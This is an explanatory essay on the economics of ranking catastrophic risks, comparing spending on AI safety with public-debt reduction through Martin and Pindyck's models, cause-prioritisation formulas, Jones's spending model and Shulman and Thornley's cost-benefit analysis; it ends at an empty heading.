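Averting both problems is better than doing nothing, but averting only one is best. People could pay to avert both, so a fixed budget doesn't force this choice. They might still avert only one because, once they have paid for that, averting the other is no longer worth the price.

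If only one catastrophe threatened, people would pay 33% of their consumption to avert it. A second threat raises this to 40%, because it would leave people poorer, and poorer people value what they save more highly. With a second catastrophe on the way, averting the first saves 0.25 units of later consumption instead of 0.5. But those units go to people who have very little, so the gain in welfare is twice as large. The second threat, which Martin and Pindyck call "background risk", raises willingness to pay whenever risk aversion is above 1.

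The same reasoning explains why the two values of 40% do not add up to 80%. Once people have averted the first catastrophe, only the second is left, and they would pay only 33% to avert it, which is less than the 35% it costs. That 33% would come out of the 60% of consumption they still have, so it equals 20% of their original consumption. Together with the first 40%, they would pay 60% to avert both. The two efforts are substitutes in the sense used above. If each cost 30% instead of 35%, people should still avert both.

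Most AI safety work costs far too little for this trade-off to matter. A $100 million programme costs about 0.0003% of GDP, and the ordinary cost-benefit test works well for projects of that size. Stopping the debt ratio from rising would take deficit cuts of roughly 2% of GDP a year, which is much closer to the costs in the model. Halting the development of advanced AI might also cost enough to matter.

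Small projects can still compete with one another when there are many of them. Martin and Pindyck consider a long list of identical small catastrophes. People would pay 2% of consumption to avert any one of them, and averting it costs 1.5%, so each is worth averting by itself. With risk aversion of 2, however, it is best to stop after averting 17, which together cost about 23% of consumption. With risk aversion of 4, it is best to stop after six.

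### Why the worst problem may not come first

Averting the worst catastrophe first and then checking whether the next is still worth averting can go wrong, as an example from Martin and Pindyck shows. The worst catastrophe costs a third of consumption to avert, and people would pay half. Two lesser ones cost a fifth each, and people would pay three-eighths to avert either. Risk aversion is again 2.

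If people can avert only one of the three catastrophes, they should choose the worst, which benefits them as much as a permanent 33% rise in consumption. Averting one of the lesser two as well raises the benefit to 39%, but averting all three lowers it to 37%, so anyone who starts with the worst would stop at two. Averting only the two lesser catastrophes is better, equivalent to a 41% rise. Averting those two costs 36% of consumption, only slightly more than averting the worst, but people would pay 55% of consumption to avert them, compared with 50% for the worst.

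Finding the best set generally requires comparing every combination, of which there are 8 for three catastrophes and 1,024 for ten. The model does rule out any project that costs more than people would pay for it.

The difficulty comes partly from assuming that people must avert each catastrophe completely or not at all. Martin and Pindyck also let people reduce each risk partly. If the first reductions are almost free and the last ones extremely expensive, the best policy reduces each risk to the point where the ratio of benefit to cost for a slightly larger reduction is the same for every risk. This is the foundation's rule, except that there is no fixed budget, and the shared ratio depends on all the other risks and on what people are doing about them.

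Martin and Pindyck applied the model to rough estimates for seven catastrophes, including a deadly virus, climate change and nuclear terrorism, but not AI or public debt. With risk aversion of 2, all but climate change and earthquakes are worth averting. With risk aversion of 4, a climate catastrophe is worth averting, but bioterrorism, storms and earthquakes are not, even though people would pay more to avert any one of these three than it would cost. Martin and Pindyck describe several of their numbers as speculative, so the example is more useful as a warning that the best choice can depend on how much weight people give to the worst outcomes.

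The result does not hold if risk aversion is exactly 1, or if both the benefits and the costs change how fast consumption grows instead of how high it is. In either case, the ordinary test works for each problem separately. Martin and Pindyck think the second case is less realistic. The full model also requires the average frequency of each catastrophe, and nobody has a reliable figure for AI.

### Catastrophes that kill

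The 2015 model also measures every catastrophe as a loss of consumption, so it includes pandemics only by converting deaths into an equivalent fall in consumption. Martin and Pindyck (2020), in *Welfare Costs of Catastrophes*, treat deaths directly. They start from the value of a statistical life, which is the amount official analysis assigns to each death avoided when a policy slightly reduces people's risk of dying. Researchers estimate it from choices such as taking a more dangerous job for higher pay, and a typical figure is seven times what a person consumes in a lifetime. With risk aversion of 2, a death counts as much as an 88% fall in that person's consumption, and a catastrophe that kills 5% of the population is as bad as one that cuts everyone's consumption by 26%.

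They apply this to pandemics in a world that also suffers deep recessions. If a pandemic comes every 50 years on average and kills about 4% of the population, people would give up about 10% of their consumption to end the threat, assuming a risk aversion of 3. Without the threat of recessions, they would give up about 40% less. If pandemics come twice as often and recessions are also a greater threat, people would give up 18%. These figures are the most that people would pay, and preventing pandemics may cost much less.

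Two earlier findings still hold. Each threat makes it more valuable to avert the other, and people would pay less to avert both than the sum of what they would pay to avert each. But the simple formula for choosing the best set no longer works, because a deadly catastrophe leaves the living and the dead with different levels of consumption. Choosing the best set now requires calculating welfare separately for every combination.

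Valuing lives in this way becomes doubtful when very many people die. Martin and Pindyck point out that it puts the lives of all Americans at about $3,000 trillion, nearly four times the present value of everything the country will produce in the next 40 years. They defend the method for pandemics on the grounds that each person's chance of dying is small, but in an extinction death would be certain. The model also treats a death as less than a total loss because it assumes that someone else receives the dead person's wealth, and after an extinction there would be nobody to receive it.

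A fiscal crisis could cause the kind of deep recession that Martin and Pindyck have in mind. Their results therefore suggest that someone who fears a fiscal crisis should be willing to pay more to prevent an AI catastrophe that most people would survive, such as an engineered pandemic, and that reducing the debt would make preventing it slightly less valuable. If AI killed everyone, no later recession could add to the loss. The main effect would then be the one described earlier, that a lower chance of extinction makes reducing the debt more worthwhile.

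## How can unrelated problems be ranked against each other?

Martin and Pindyck's method needs a cost and a benefit for every catastrophe it compares. For most problems nobody has reliable figures for either, yet donors and governments still have to choose. *Cause prioritisation* means comparing whole problems by how much good additional effort on each would do. It is most common in effective altruism, a movement of people who try to work out how to do the most good with their money and careers. Estimating the good directly is very hard, so they usually break the problem into three easier estimates.

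### Three ratios

The careers charity 80,000 Hours gives the standard version. 80,000 Hours' *A framework for comparing global problems in terms of expected impact* uses three factors, which effective altruists usually call importance, tractability and neglectedness:

- Importance = good done / percentage of the problem solved
- Tractability = percentage of the problem solved / percentage increase in resources
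- Neglectedness = percentage increase in resources / additional dollar

Multiplying the three factors cancels out "percentage of the problem solved" and "percentage increase in resources", leaving good done per additional dollar. In a talk, Cotton-Barratt (2016) expressed the same idea with calculus. If V is the value achieved, S the share of the problem solved and W the work already going into it, then dV/dW = (dV/dS) × (W · dS/dW) × (1/W). The last term is neglectedness. An extra $10 million is a 1% increase for a field that spends $1 billion a year, but it doubles the budget of a field that spends $10 million.

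The next table applies the formula to AI safety work and deficit reduction. All the inputs are invented. For deficit reduction, "resources" means money spent on analysing, negotiating and campaigning for a smaller deficit. The tax rises and spending cuts are the solution itself, and the benefit is net of the harm they do.

| | AI safety work | Deficit reduction |
|---|---|---|
| Benefit of solving the whole problem | $10 trillion | $2 trillion |
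| Importance: benefit per 1% solved | $100 billion | $20 billion |
| Tractability: share solved by 1% more resources | 0.01% | 0.001% |
| Resources now, per year | $1 billion | $100 million |
| Neglectedness: cost of 1% more resources | $10 million | $1 million |
| Good done per additional dollar | $100 | $20 |

For AI safety, increasing resources by 1% costs $10 million and solves 0.01% of the problem, which is worth $1 billion. For deficit reduction, a 1% increase costs $1 million and produces a benefit worth $20 million. Deficit reduction has low tractability more because of politics than ignorance, since the possible solutions are well known. The IMF's *Editor's Letter* (2026) lists higher taxes, lower spending, more inflation, or more borrowing in the hope that lenders stay calm.

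AI safety work comes out five times better than work on the deficit, but making any one of its inputs ten times less favorable reverses the ranking. If 1% more resources would solve only 0.001% of the problem, an additional dollar does $10 of good, half as much as on the deficit. The result is the same if the field already spends $10 billion a year, or if an AI catastrophe is ten times less likely than assumed in the $10 trillion estimate. Experts' estimates of that likelihood differ by much more than a factor of ten.

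80,000 Hours allows for such errors by scoring each factor on a logarithmic scale, where two extra points mean a tenfold increase, and adding the scores. It is reasonably confident in a ranking only if the totals differ by at least four points, or a factor of 100. It would treat a fivefold advantage, about 1.4 points, as a close call.

### Converting lives into output

Both benefits in the example were already in dollars, but in practice somebody has to decide how much economic growth a given reduction in extinction risk is worth. 80,000 Hours' scoring table gives the same score to lowering extinction risk by 0.01 percentage points and to raising the world's output by $1 trillion a year.

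The 1.4% gain that CBO expects from a steady debt ratio is about $450 billion a year at the US economy's current size. By this conversion, that is worth as much as lowering the risk of extinction by 0.0045 percentage points. Someone who puts the chance of extinction from AI at 5% would therefore score AI risk as about 1,100 times as important as the debt. This score doesn't consider whether anyone can do anything about either problem.

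Almost all of that gap comes from the conversion rate. 80,000 Hours chose the rate from a *longtermist* perspective, which gives great weight to future generations. It warns that such conversions are extremely uncertain and admits that this part of its framework is out of date. Someone who thinks a little extinction risk is worth accepting for a lot of growth would use a different rate, and more data about AI or debt would not show which rate was right.

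The ranking also depends on how broadly each problem is defined. Malaria looks more promising than global health as a whole because it is an unusually good opportunity within global health. A campaigner could get opposite rankings by comparing "public debt" with "AI-designed pathogens" or "AI risk" with "errors in Medicare payments". A fair comparison uses problems of similar breadth and defines each problem the same way for all three factors.

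A high score also does not mean society should spend more in total on that problem than on others. Cotton-Barratt imagines one site with a little gold near the surface and another with much more gold deep underground. The first miner should go to the easy site, and the next ten to the deep one. Someone could consistently think both that Congress should spend far more time on the debt than on AI over the next decade and that a young economist choosing a career today would do more good in AI policy.

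### The opportunity-cost argument for AI safety work

80,000 Hours' *How we rank the world's most pressing problems* puts the risks of advanced AI first, including loss of control and the use of AI by dictators to concentrate power. The case for putting AI safety work ahead of other problems usually has three premises:

1. The stakes are very high.
2. Few people are working on the problem.
3. There is limited time to act.

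From these its supporters conclude that one more person or dollar would do more good here than almost anywhere else.

The first premise is about both people alive today and, as in Bostrom's argument, people who might live later. 80,000 Hours compares a nuclear war that kills 99% of people with one that kills everyone. For people alive now, the second is only slightly worse. But if the Earth stays habitable for 100 million years, with one generation per century, the second war also prevents a million future generations from existing.

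For the second premise, 80,000 Hours estimates that about 1,000 people work on keeping AI systems aligned with human intentions and under control, and that only tens work on some other AI risks. Olson (2026) estimated in *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don't* that the people focused on making AI safe might fit on a single transatlantic flight, and called investment in safety roles a rounding error beside the money spent on making systems more powerful. That contrast may be a reason to think the risk is growing, but neglectedness in the formula depends only on how much effort goes into safety.

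Limited time is a reason to work on AI now and on slower problems later. Cotton-Barratt points out that if a challenge arrives next year, people who start work in five years cannot help with it. The order in which technologies arrive can matter too. In his metaphor, miners who discover dynamite before the drill destroy gold that nobody can recover. By contrast, a later Congress can still reduce the debt, though at a higher cost. But a short deadline makes some work worthless, such as a ten-year research programme if the dangerous systems are two years away.

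The conclusion does not follow from these three premises, because they leave open whether more work would lower the risk. Cotton-Barratt's example is a perpetual motion machine, which would be wonderful to have, but almost nobody is trying to build one because it cannot work. People who support AI safety work therefore need a fourth premise, that some projects have a realistic chance of helping. They also have to say what the extra people would otherwise do, since society loses less when an engineer leaves advertising software for AI testing than when one leaves vaccine research.

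### Is AI safety work still neglected?

The second premise has weakened. According to the *AI safety funder bulletin*, Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), the field's largest funder, gave about $400 million to AI safety in 2025 and expects to give $1 billion in 2026. Many of the bulletin's figures are rough guesses, but several other funders also expect large increases.

How much this matters depends on how quickly returns diminish. Effective altruists often assume that progress grows with the logarithm of the resources invested, so that every doubling solves about the same share of the problem. In *Areas of endeavour*, Cotton-Barratt defends this assumption for research of unknown difficulty. Suppose that solving a problem might take anywhere from $1 million to $1 billion, and that each of the three tenfold increases in that range is equally likely to produce the solution. Going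 from $1 million to $10 million then offers the same one-in-three chance of success as going from $100 million to $1 billion, which costs 100 times as much.

On this assumption, an additional dollar does half as much good when the field is twice as large. If all AI safety funding grew by the same factor of 2.5 as Coefficient Giving's, the next dollar would do 40% as much good as before. In the invented example, it would do $40 of good instead of $100, which is still more than the $20 for deficit reduction. The advantage would disappear once the field had grown fivefold.

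80,000 Hours' *How to choose which world problem to focus on* reports that in the 2000s, expanding vaccination in sub-Saharan Africa would have saved a life for about $300 in today's money. Large organisations have since taken most of those opportunities, and the cheapest global health programmes now cost around $3,000 per life saved.

Whether AI safety still counts as neglected also depends on the measure used, people or money. On the 80,000 Hours scale, a problem with 1,000 full-time workers gets six points for neglectedness, but one with $1 billion a year in funding gets four, and 80,000 Hours tells readers to use the lower score. Measured by money, AI safety work is now less neglected than the campaign against factory farming, which receives about $400 million a year. It is still more neglected than climate change, which receives $6–10 billion a year from philanthropists alone.

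Growth in the field doesn't necessarily make AI safety work a worse choice overall, because the importance of the problem can rise at the same time. Someone who now thinks a catastrophe is three times as likely as they did in 2024 could rank the work just as highly even if funding had tripled. But people who still describe the field as a handful of researchers with almost no money are relying on outdated information.

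### Is neglect a good guide?

John Halstead, who worked on these questions at the charity adviser Founders Pledge, argued that effective altruists rely too much on the formula. Anyone who can fill in all three ratios already knows what an additional dollar would achieve, and could have estimated that directly. He cited an estimate that a $20 billion system for detecting and deflecting asteroids would save lives at $2.50 each. We can see that this would be a bargain without knowing how much the world already spends on asteroids.

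Halstead also pointed out that neglect is a reason to favor a problem only if work on it has diminishing returns, which is not true of every problem. In a full House of Representatives, a deficit bill fails with 217 votes and passes with 218, so the effort that wins the last vote achieves more than all the effort before it. An agreement on AI testing might similarly do little until the last major country signs.

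Defenders of the formula reply that its separate parts are easier to estimate and check. Most people couldn't say what $1,000 would do for AI safety, but they can make a reasonable guess about how large the field is and what doubling it might achieve. 80,000 Hours once scored tractability by impression, but *Changes to how 80,000 Hours prioritises the world's problems* records that it switched to asking what share of a problem a doubling of resources would solve. According to *Most problems fall within a 100x tractability range (under certain assumptions)*, that share rarely differs between problems by more than a factor of 100, while their importance can easily differ by a factor of 300. If so, problems can often be ranked by importance and neglectedness alone.

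The same article makes an exception for problems that nobody has a feasible plan to solve, and sceptics of AI safety work would say that AI is one of them. 80,000 Hours accepts that neglect is a reason to work on a problem only if others ignore it for bad reasons. People may neglect AI risk because future generations can't vote, which is a bad reason, or because they have looked for useful projects and found none, which is a good one. Halstead's direct approach seems better when there is a specific project to assess. The formula is more useful earlier, for deciding which problems to look into.

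### Comparing a judgement with a projection

Many people are reluctant to compare AI risk with debt because debt projections rest on financial records, while a 5% chance of AI catastrophe is a matter of opinion. *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI*, a position paper from the campaign group AlgorithmWatch, argues that expected value calculations work best with frequencies from repeated trials, such as coin flips. It says that probabilities about human-level AI come instead from polling experts about something unprecedented, and that treating the two alike gives speculation a false precision.

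The contrast between debt projections and estimates of AI risk is smaller than it looks, because debt projections are reliable only about how much a government will owe. Ranking debt as a problem also requires estimating how much harm it will do, including the chance of a fiscal crisis. The United States has never gone through a fiscal crisis at a debt ratio of 175%, so comparing the harm from debt with the harm from AI means comparing two judgements.

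A lack of data does not justify treating a risk as zero. A government that spends nothing on AI safety because the probability of harm is unknown acts as it would if that probability were negligible.

Discounting weak evidence is still reasonable. Perhaps 75% or more of rigorously evaluated social programmes have little or no effect or do harm, according to an expert whom 80,000 Hours quotes, and most AI safety projects have had no comparable test. Suppose that one in ten AI projects that appear to do $100 of good per dollar really does, while the rest achieve nothing. The expected return is then $10 per dollar. If three-quarters of the deficit projects that appear to do $20 of good per dollar really do, and the rest achieve nothing, their expected return is $15, and the deficit comes first. The discount can therefore change the ranking even if AI risk is real. 80,000 Hours similarly adjusts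 its own scores, which imply that work on some problems is 10,000 times as effective as work on others, because it doesn't believe the differences are that large.

### How much is the far future worth?

The philosopher David Thorstad has challenged the claim that preventing extinction is astronomically valuable. In *High Risk, Low Reward* (2023), he shows that a high risk of extinction can make surviving any one century less valuable, because humanity would probably die out soon afterwards.

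Suppose that each century humanity survives is worth v, and that the risk of extinction is r in every century. If humanity survives this century, the expected value of this century and all later ones is v/r. With a risk of 20%, that is 5v. Halving this century's risk adds 10 percentage points to the chance of survival, which is worth 0.1 × 5v, or 0.5v. With a risk of 2%, the future is worth 50v, but halving this century's risk adds only one percentage point, which is also worth 0.5v. Even removing this century's risk would be worth only v, the value of one century. The million future generations have almost no effect on the result, because few of them would live.

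Longtermists answer that the risk may not stay constant. If it is 20% this century, while people learn to handle dangerous technology, and 0.1% in every century after that, surviving this century is worth 1,000v and halving this century's risk is worth 100v. Thorstad replies that this requires a very large and lasting fall in risk, and he sees little reason to expect one. People who believe the future is astronomically valuable therefore have to argue that later centuries will be much safer, as well as that this one is dangerous.

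Even if Thorstad is right, AI risk could still be more important than debt. In his simple model, lowering this century's risk by a hundredth, for example from 20% to 19.8%, is worth 1% of the value of a century for the whole world. That is a very large benefit compared with what the American economy would gain from a steady debt ratio. But it no longer outweighs every other consideration, so it matters much more whether AI safety work would lower the risk that much, and at what cost.

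### Who sets the priorities?

AlgorithmWatch takes long-term risks seriously but objects to letting these calculations set policy. It argues that people who talk about superintelligence treat it as inevitable, although society could choose not to build it, and that this leaves citizens to discuss only how to make it safe. It also argues that calculations about trillions of future lives look neutral but give no weight to values that are hard to count, such as dignity, and favour dangers with short, simple causes. AlgorithmWatch considers it comparably plausible that human rights violations could erode democracy and leave governments unable to cooperate, exposing humanity to other catastrophes, but says longtermists give this much less attention.

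The method can accommodate some of these objections. Someone who puts the chance of an AI catastrophe at 5% is not calling it inevitable, and can count not building the technology as one way to lower the risk. They can also score democratic decline like any other danger, although the chain of events AlgorithmWatch describes is as speculative as the scenarios it criticises. Rights are harder to include. A person who believes governments must never trade basic rights for other benefits cannot express that belief as a large number, because a larger number would always outweigh it. They could use the formula only to choose between policies that respect those rights.

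The complaint about power is harder to answer. AlgorithmWatch notes that a fellowship programme run by Open Philanthropy placed a technology adviser with Senator Martin Heinrich in 2022, and that Heinrich later became one of four senators leading the Senate's work on AI. This does not show that the adviser changed any policy, and groups that worry about the debt also try to influence Congress. But nobody elected the people who made these rankings. Future generations cannot vote, a point people also raise about public debt. That is a reason for legislators to listen to such groups, but not to accept their estimates without public argument.

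### Dividing resources without a single scale

In his 2016 essay "Worldview Diversification", Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of Open Philanthropy, proposed a way for funders to avoid relying on one ranking. A worldview here is a set of moral and practical assumptions, such as that future generations matter as much as people alive today, or that donors should support only what has strong evidence. The funder sets aside a substantial share of its money for each worldview it finds plausible, then looks for the best projects within each share.

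Without such a rule, a donor can end up giving all their money to the cause favored by one view. Suppose a donor thinks there is only a 10% chance that longtermists are right, but if they are, AI safety work does 1,000 times as much good as anything else. Multiplying the two gives AI safety an average advantage of 100 to 1, so the donor would give it everything while believing that the view behind the decision is probably wrong. A donor who diversifies might give AI safety 30% and spend the rest on problems that look best on other assumptions.

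Karnofsky's reasons for dividing funding among worldviews include that returns diminish within each one and that experience in several fields is useful if the funder later changes its mind. In 2025 about two-fifths of Coefficient Giving's roughly $1 billion in grants went to AI safety, one of a dozen causes it supports.

However, the method does not determine how large each share should be. A 10% chance that a worldview is right does not imply that it should get 10% of the money. Each share also has its own shadow price, so anyone who is sure which worldview is correct will think the funder is wasting money on the others. The method also works only with resources that can be divided. For example, a committee with one free date for a hearing cannot usefully give three-tenths of it to AI.

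### Official risk rankings

Governments and international organisations usually compare unrelated dangers by how likely and how harmful they are. In 1987, about 75 managers and experts at the US Environmental Protection Agency compared 31 environmental problems in a report called *Unfinished Business*. They ranked the problems separately by risk of cancer, other illnesses, damage to nature, and damage to things like property, and did not combine the rankings. They found that the agency's priorities followed public opinion more closely than their own estimates of risk. For example, hazardous waste sites received a lot of effort despite ranking fairly low, while radon gas in homes ranked high and received less.

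The report left out, by design, how difficult or expensive each problem would be to control, so it could not show where the agency's next dollar would do the most good. If radon had been impossible to remove and waste sites cheap to clean up, the agency's priorities might have been right. National risk registers have the same limit. UK officials describe a reasonable worst case for each risk and place it on a grid of likelihood and impact. This helps emergency planners decide what to prepare for, but a risk can rank high on both measures because nobody knows how to reduce it.

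For its *Global Risks Report 2026*, the World Economic Forum asked more than 1,300 experts how severe various risks would be. They ranked "adverse outcomes of AI technologies" 30th over the next two years but fifth over the next ten. Debt was outside the top ten for both periods. These categories are broader than AI risk and public debt, since the first includes harms well short of catastrophe and the second includes corporate and household debt. Even with narrower categories, a minister could not use these ranks to choose between an AI testing programme and a deficit bill, because the experts rated how much harm each problem would cause, not how much of it either policy would prevent.

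## How much public spending could reducing AI risk justify?

Before a government pays for a safer road, its economists usually compare the cost with the number of deaths the road would prevent, multiplied by the value of a statistical life. A few researchers have applied the same test to AI risk. This requires estimating how far spending would lower the risk, and most of the disagreement is about that estimate.

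### From Covid to $100,000 per person

The largest sums come from the Stanford economist Charles Jones, whose paper *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.’s Existential Risk?* (2025) starts with the Covid-19 pandemic. Americans faced a mortality risk of roughly 0.3% and cut back economic activity by nearly 4% of GDP. Many experts think the risk from advanced AI over the next decade is at least as large. If losing 4% of GDP was a reasonable response to Covid, a similar sacrifice might be reasonable for AI.

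Jones doesn't put much weight on the analogy. The pandemic was short, and nobody has shown that 4% was the right amount. Covid was also already killing people, and the public could see that staying at home offered protection. The comparison mainly suggests that people will accept large losses to avoid a small chance of death.

His second argument uses the value of a statistical life, which US agencies put at around $10 million. Avoiding a 1% chance of death is then worth $100,000 per person, which is more than a year's GDP per person (about $85,000). Spread over the 10 to 20 years in which the danger might arrive, it comes to between 5% and 10% of income a year, without counting any benefit to future generations.

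The $100,000 is what people would pay to remove the whole risk, and no programme can promise to do that. In the *A.I. and Our Economic Future* slides from May, Jones (2026) calls the calculation "incomplete" because it ignores how effective the spending would be. The calculation may also overstate what people would pay, because the $10 million figure reflects what they would pay to avoid much smaller risks, often about 1 in 10,000. Someone who would pay $1,000 to avoid a risk that small may be unable to pay $100,000 to avoid one a hundred times as large, and each additional dollar would be harder to give up than the last.

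### The model

Jones's model deals with both problems. One person stands for the whole population and has an income of y. They choose an amount x to spend on lowering the risk and consume the rest, c = y − x. Extinction can happen once, at the end of a period of about ten years, with a probability δ(x) that falls as x rises. The person chooses x to make this sum as large as possible:

u(y − x) + (1 − δ(x)) · β · V

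Here u is the wellbeing that comes from consumption, V is the value of the rest of the person's life if they survive, and β reduces that value slightly because it lies in the future. The best x satisfies the first-order condition:

u′(c) = −δ′(x) · β · V

In words, people should keep spending until the last dollar costs them as much wellbeing in lost consumption as it brings through a better chance of survival. If s is the share of income spent, the condition becomes:

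s/(1 − s) = effectiveness × remaining risk × value of life relative to consumption

Effectiveness is the percentage by which the risk falls when spending rises by 1%. Jones suggests a cautious value of 0.01, along with a risk of 1% and a life worth 180 times a year's consumption. Multiplying the three gives 1.8%, so spending at least that share of GDP could be worthwhile.

For the full calculation, he has to specify how spending lowers the risk. In the baseline, the probability of extinction is 1% with no spending, and spending can remove at most half of that. Spending one year's GDP removes half of the removable part, which lowers the risk to 0.75%. A second year's GDP lowers it to 0.625%. Spending g years' worth of GDP leaves a risk of 0.5% + 0.5% × 0.5^g.

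With these assumptions, Jones finds that the best policy is to spend 15.8% of GDP every year for ten years. He then changes one assumption at a time.

| Change from Jones's baseline | Best spending per year, share of GDP | Risk that remains |
|---|---|---|
| None | 15.8% | 0.67% |
| Initial risk is 0.5% | 8.3% | 0.39% |
| Initial risk is 2% | 23.2% | 1.20% |
| Only 20% of the risk is removable | 5.9% | 0.93% |
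| A year's GDP removes 20% of the removable risk | 7.2% | 0.93% |
| The danger comes after 20 years | 10.2% | 0.62% |
| Future people count, in a number equal to today's population | 29.5% | 0.56% |

The best amount to spend is zero when even the first dollar does too little good. By Jones's approximate rule, this happens when the product of three numbers is below 1. The numbers are the share of the removable risk that spending a year's GDP would remove (0.5 in the baseline), the number of years (10), and the value of removing all the removable risk, measured in years of GDP (0.6). The baseline product is 3. It would be 0.6 if the money were five times less effective, and 0.3 if the risk were 0.1% instead of 1%.

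Because these inputs are uncertain, Jones also ran the model 10 million times with values drawn at random. The initial risk varied between 0% and 2%, and the share of it that could be removed varied between 0% and 100%. The best level of spending averaged 8.1% of GDP. It was at least 1% of GDP in 65.1% of the runs and zero in 33.1%. When the initial risk could be as high as 10%, the average rose to 20.7% of GDP, and the share of runs in which the best level was zero fell to 12.8%.

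The averages depend on the ranges Jones chose. He assumes that spending a year's GDP would eliminate between 0% and 99% of the removable risk, with every value equally likely, so the figure is above 50% in about half of the runs. A figure of 1% or less, which a skeptic might suspect is right, appears in about one run in a hundred.

### A problem with the baseline

Jones's percentages appear too high on his own assumptions. He estimates that removing all of the removable risk would be worth 60% of one year's GDP. But spending 15.8% of GDP a year for ten years adds up to 158% of a year's GDP and removes only two-thirds of that risk. People would be paying about four times what the benefit is worth to them.

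In his August 2025 slides, Jones describes the baseline as spending a year's GDP to cut the risk from 1% to 0.75%. At $10 million per life, that cut of 0.25 percentage points is worth $25,000 per person, but it would cost about $85,000.

The cause seems to be a mismatch of units. The model measures the value of life in years of consumption, but compares it with the cost of one year of spending, when people would pay for ten. Counting all ten years reduces the benefit per dollar to a tenth. The optimal amount of spending in the baseline is then zero. Of the scenarios in the table, only the one that counts future people still justifies any spending, about 2.6% of GDP a year. The simpler formula's result falls from 1.8% of GDP to about 0.18% a year, or more than $50 billion.

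If the chance of extinction within the decade is as high as 5%, the corrected model still supports spending about 8% of GDP a year. The median answer in the 2023 survey of AI researchers was also 5%, but that estimate was not limited to a single decade. Jones's conclusion may still be right for people who think the danger is both large and near. It is much less secure for someone who puts the risk at 1%, the example meant to show that even a small risk justifies large spending.

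Jones's public statements are more modest than his model. Gilson (2026), writing for Stanford's business school, quotes him as unsure of the right number but confident that it is "way bigger than anything we're spending now". In his May slides, he says $100 billion a year, a third of 1% of GDP, is easy to justify. Over ten years, that would be $1 trillion, or about $3,000 for each American. At $10 million per life, the spending would be worthwhile if it lowered everyone's chance of dying by 0.03 percentage points, for example from 1% to 0.97%.

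### A smaller package

In *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, Carl Shulman and Elliott Thornley start from particular programmes instead of a share of GDP. They consider nuclear war, engineered pandemics and AI together, and define a global catastrophe as an event that kills at least 5 billion people.

They take most of their probabilities from the philosopher Toby Ord, who estimates a 10% chance of an AI catastrophe over the next century, based on a 50% chance of human-level AI and a 20% chance that it leads to catastrophe. He puts the chance of catastrophe from an engineered pandemic at 3% and the chance of full-scale nuclear war at 5%. Together these imply a 17% risk over the century, or about 1.85% per decade if the risk is constant. With fewer than 9 billion people alive, a catastrophe that kills 5 billion would kill at least five in nine, so each American has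 about a 1% chance of dying this way in the next decade, roughly ten times their chance of dying in a car accident.

The assumption that risk is spread evenly over the century matters most for AI. Someone who expects human-level AI by 2035 would put much more of Ord's 10% into the next ten years than an even spread does, while someone who expects it in 2090 would put almost none there.

Shulman and Thornley then list what the US government could do about the three dangers and what it would cost.

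| Programme | Cost over ten years |
|---|---|
| Biosecurity measures from the Biden administration's 2023 budget | $176.4 billion |
| A network that monitors wastewater for new pathogens | $122.4 billion |
| More staff and money for the Biological Weapons Convention | $0.8 billion |
| Measures against nuclear war | up to $10 billion |
| AI safety research and governance | up to $10 billion |
| Total | $319.6 billion |

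Shulman and Thornley round the package's total cost up to $400 billion and assume that it lowers the chance of a global catastrophe this decade by 0.1 percentage points. That would save 181,500 American lives on average. At $7 million each, the lowest figure the Department of Transportation uses, those lives are worth $1.27 trillion. They assume that the government pays the full cost at the start and gets the whole benefit after ten years. Discounting by 7% a year, the highest standard rate, leaves $646 billion. Even if only Americans alive today count, the benefit is about $517 billion, still well above the cost.

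The 0.1-percentage-point reduction in risk is a judgement. Shulman and Thornley ask readers to imagine 1,000 worlds that fit what we know about ours, and claim that the package would prevent a catastrophe in at least one of them. They think a reduction of 0.5 points is more realistic. With a 0.5-point reduction, a value of $11.8 million per life and a discount rate of 3%, the benefit is more than 20 times the cost.

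AI accounts for more than half of the risk in this calculation but about 3% of the package's cost. On the same cautious assumptions, $10 billion of AI safety work would pay for itself if it lowered the chance of a global catastrophe by about one in 65,000. That is a much easier test than Jones's, because spending 1% of GDP a year for ten years would cost about 300 times as much.

Historical evidence also supports the pandemic measures in a way it doesn't support the AI measures. Covid cost the United States an estimated $16 trillion, and pandemics that severe have come about once a century. Preventing a fifth of them would be worth $32 billion a year, more than the pandemic measures cost, even if an engineered pathogen never threatens civilisation. There is no similar record of AI disasters from which to estimate the value of preventing those too small to threaten civilisation.

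### Why leave out future generations?

Shulman and Thornley are sympathetic to longtermists, but they think a democratic government cannot base its policy on the value of future generations. If the loss of future generations outweighs everything else, a tiny reduction in risk justifies almost any sacrifice today. A government that followed this reasoning might cut Social Security and medical care to pay for underground colonies whose residents were trained to rebuild civilisation, and voters would soon remove it from office.

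Cost-benefit analysis starts from what citizens would pay for their own safety, so the policies it supports rarely require them to give up much more than they gain. American agencies have had to use it for major regulations since the Reagan administration. Applying it to catastrophes as well would be a smaller change for these agencies than adopting a new moral theory.

Shulman and Thornley also think longtermists would lose little by accepting this limit, because the most effective ways of preventing extinction already pass the ordinary test. Further spending achieves less, partly because precautions overlap. Suppose there is a 10% chance that an engineered pathogen escapes and a 10% chance that an escape leads to extinction, which makes the total risk 1%. Safer laboratories would halve the first chance, and early detection would halve the second. Either measure alone would reduce the total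 risk by 0.5 percentage points, but adding the other would reduce it by only another 0.25.

Elected politicians can also act on moral grounds that voters have not yet accepted, as some did when they ended slavery. Shulman and Thornley allow for moral argument, but they want it to work by changing what citizens are willing to pay for. If Americans came to care enough about future generations to contribute $5 a year each, the government could spend $1.65 billion a year on refuges that would help survivors rebuild. Limiting spending to what citizens are willing to pay for seems sensible for very costly policies. The limit matters little for $10 billion of AI safety work, which would be too small a burden to turn voters against a government.

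### From the average dollar to the next one

A package can pass a cost-benefit test as a whole even if part of it costs more than it is worth. Suppose the first $200 billion of Shulman and Thornley's package brings $500 billion of the $646 billion benefit. The second $200 billion then brings only $146 billion, and the government should not spend it. This pattern is likely because the precautions overlap.

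The result also depends on the country's population. A country with a fifth of America's population would save about a fifth as many of its own citizens for the same money, so it might reject a package that the United States should accept. Shulman and Thornley suggest that countries could share the cost of programmes too expensive for any one of them, but such agreements are hard to reach.

The best defence of the package is its cautious assumptions. If it lowers the risk by 0.5 points instead of 0.1, the benefit is five times as large, and the second $200 billion in the example brings $730 billion in benefits. But Congress should test each programme separately, because the case for monitoring wastewater does not justify spending on AI research.

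### Does money lower AI risk?

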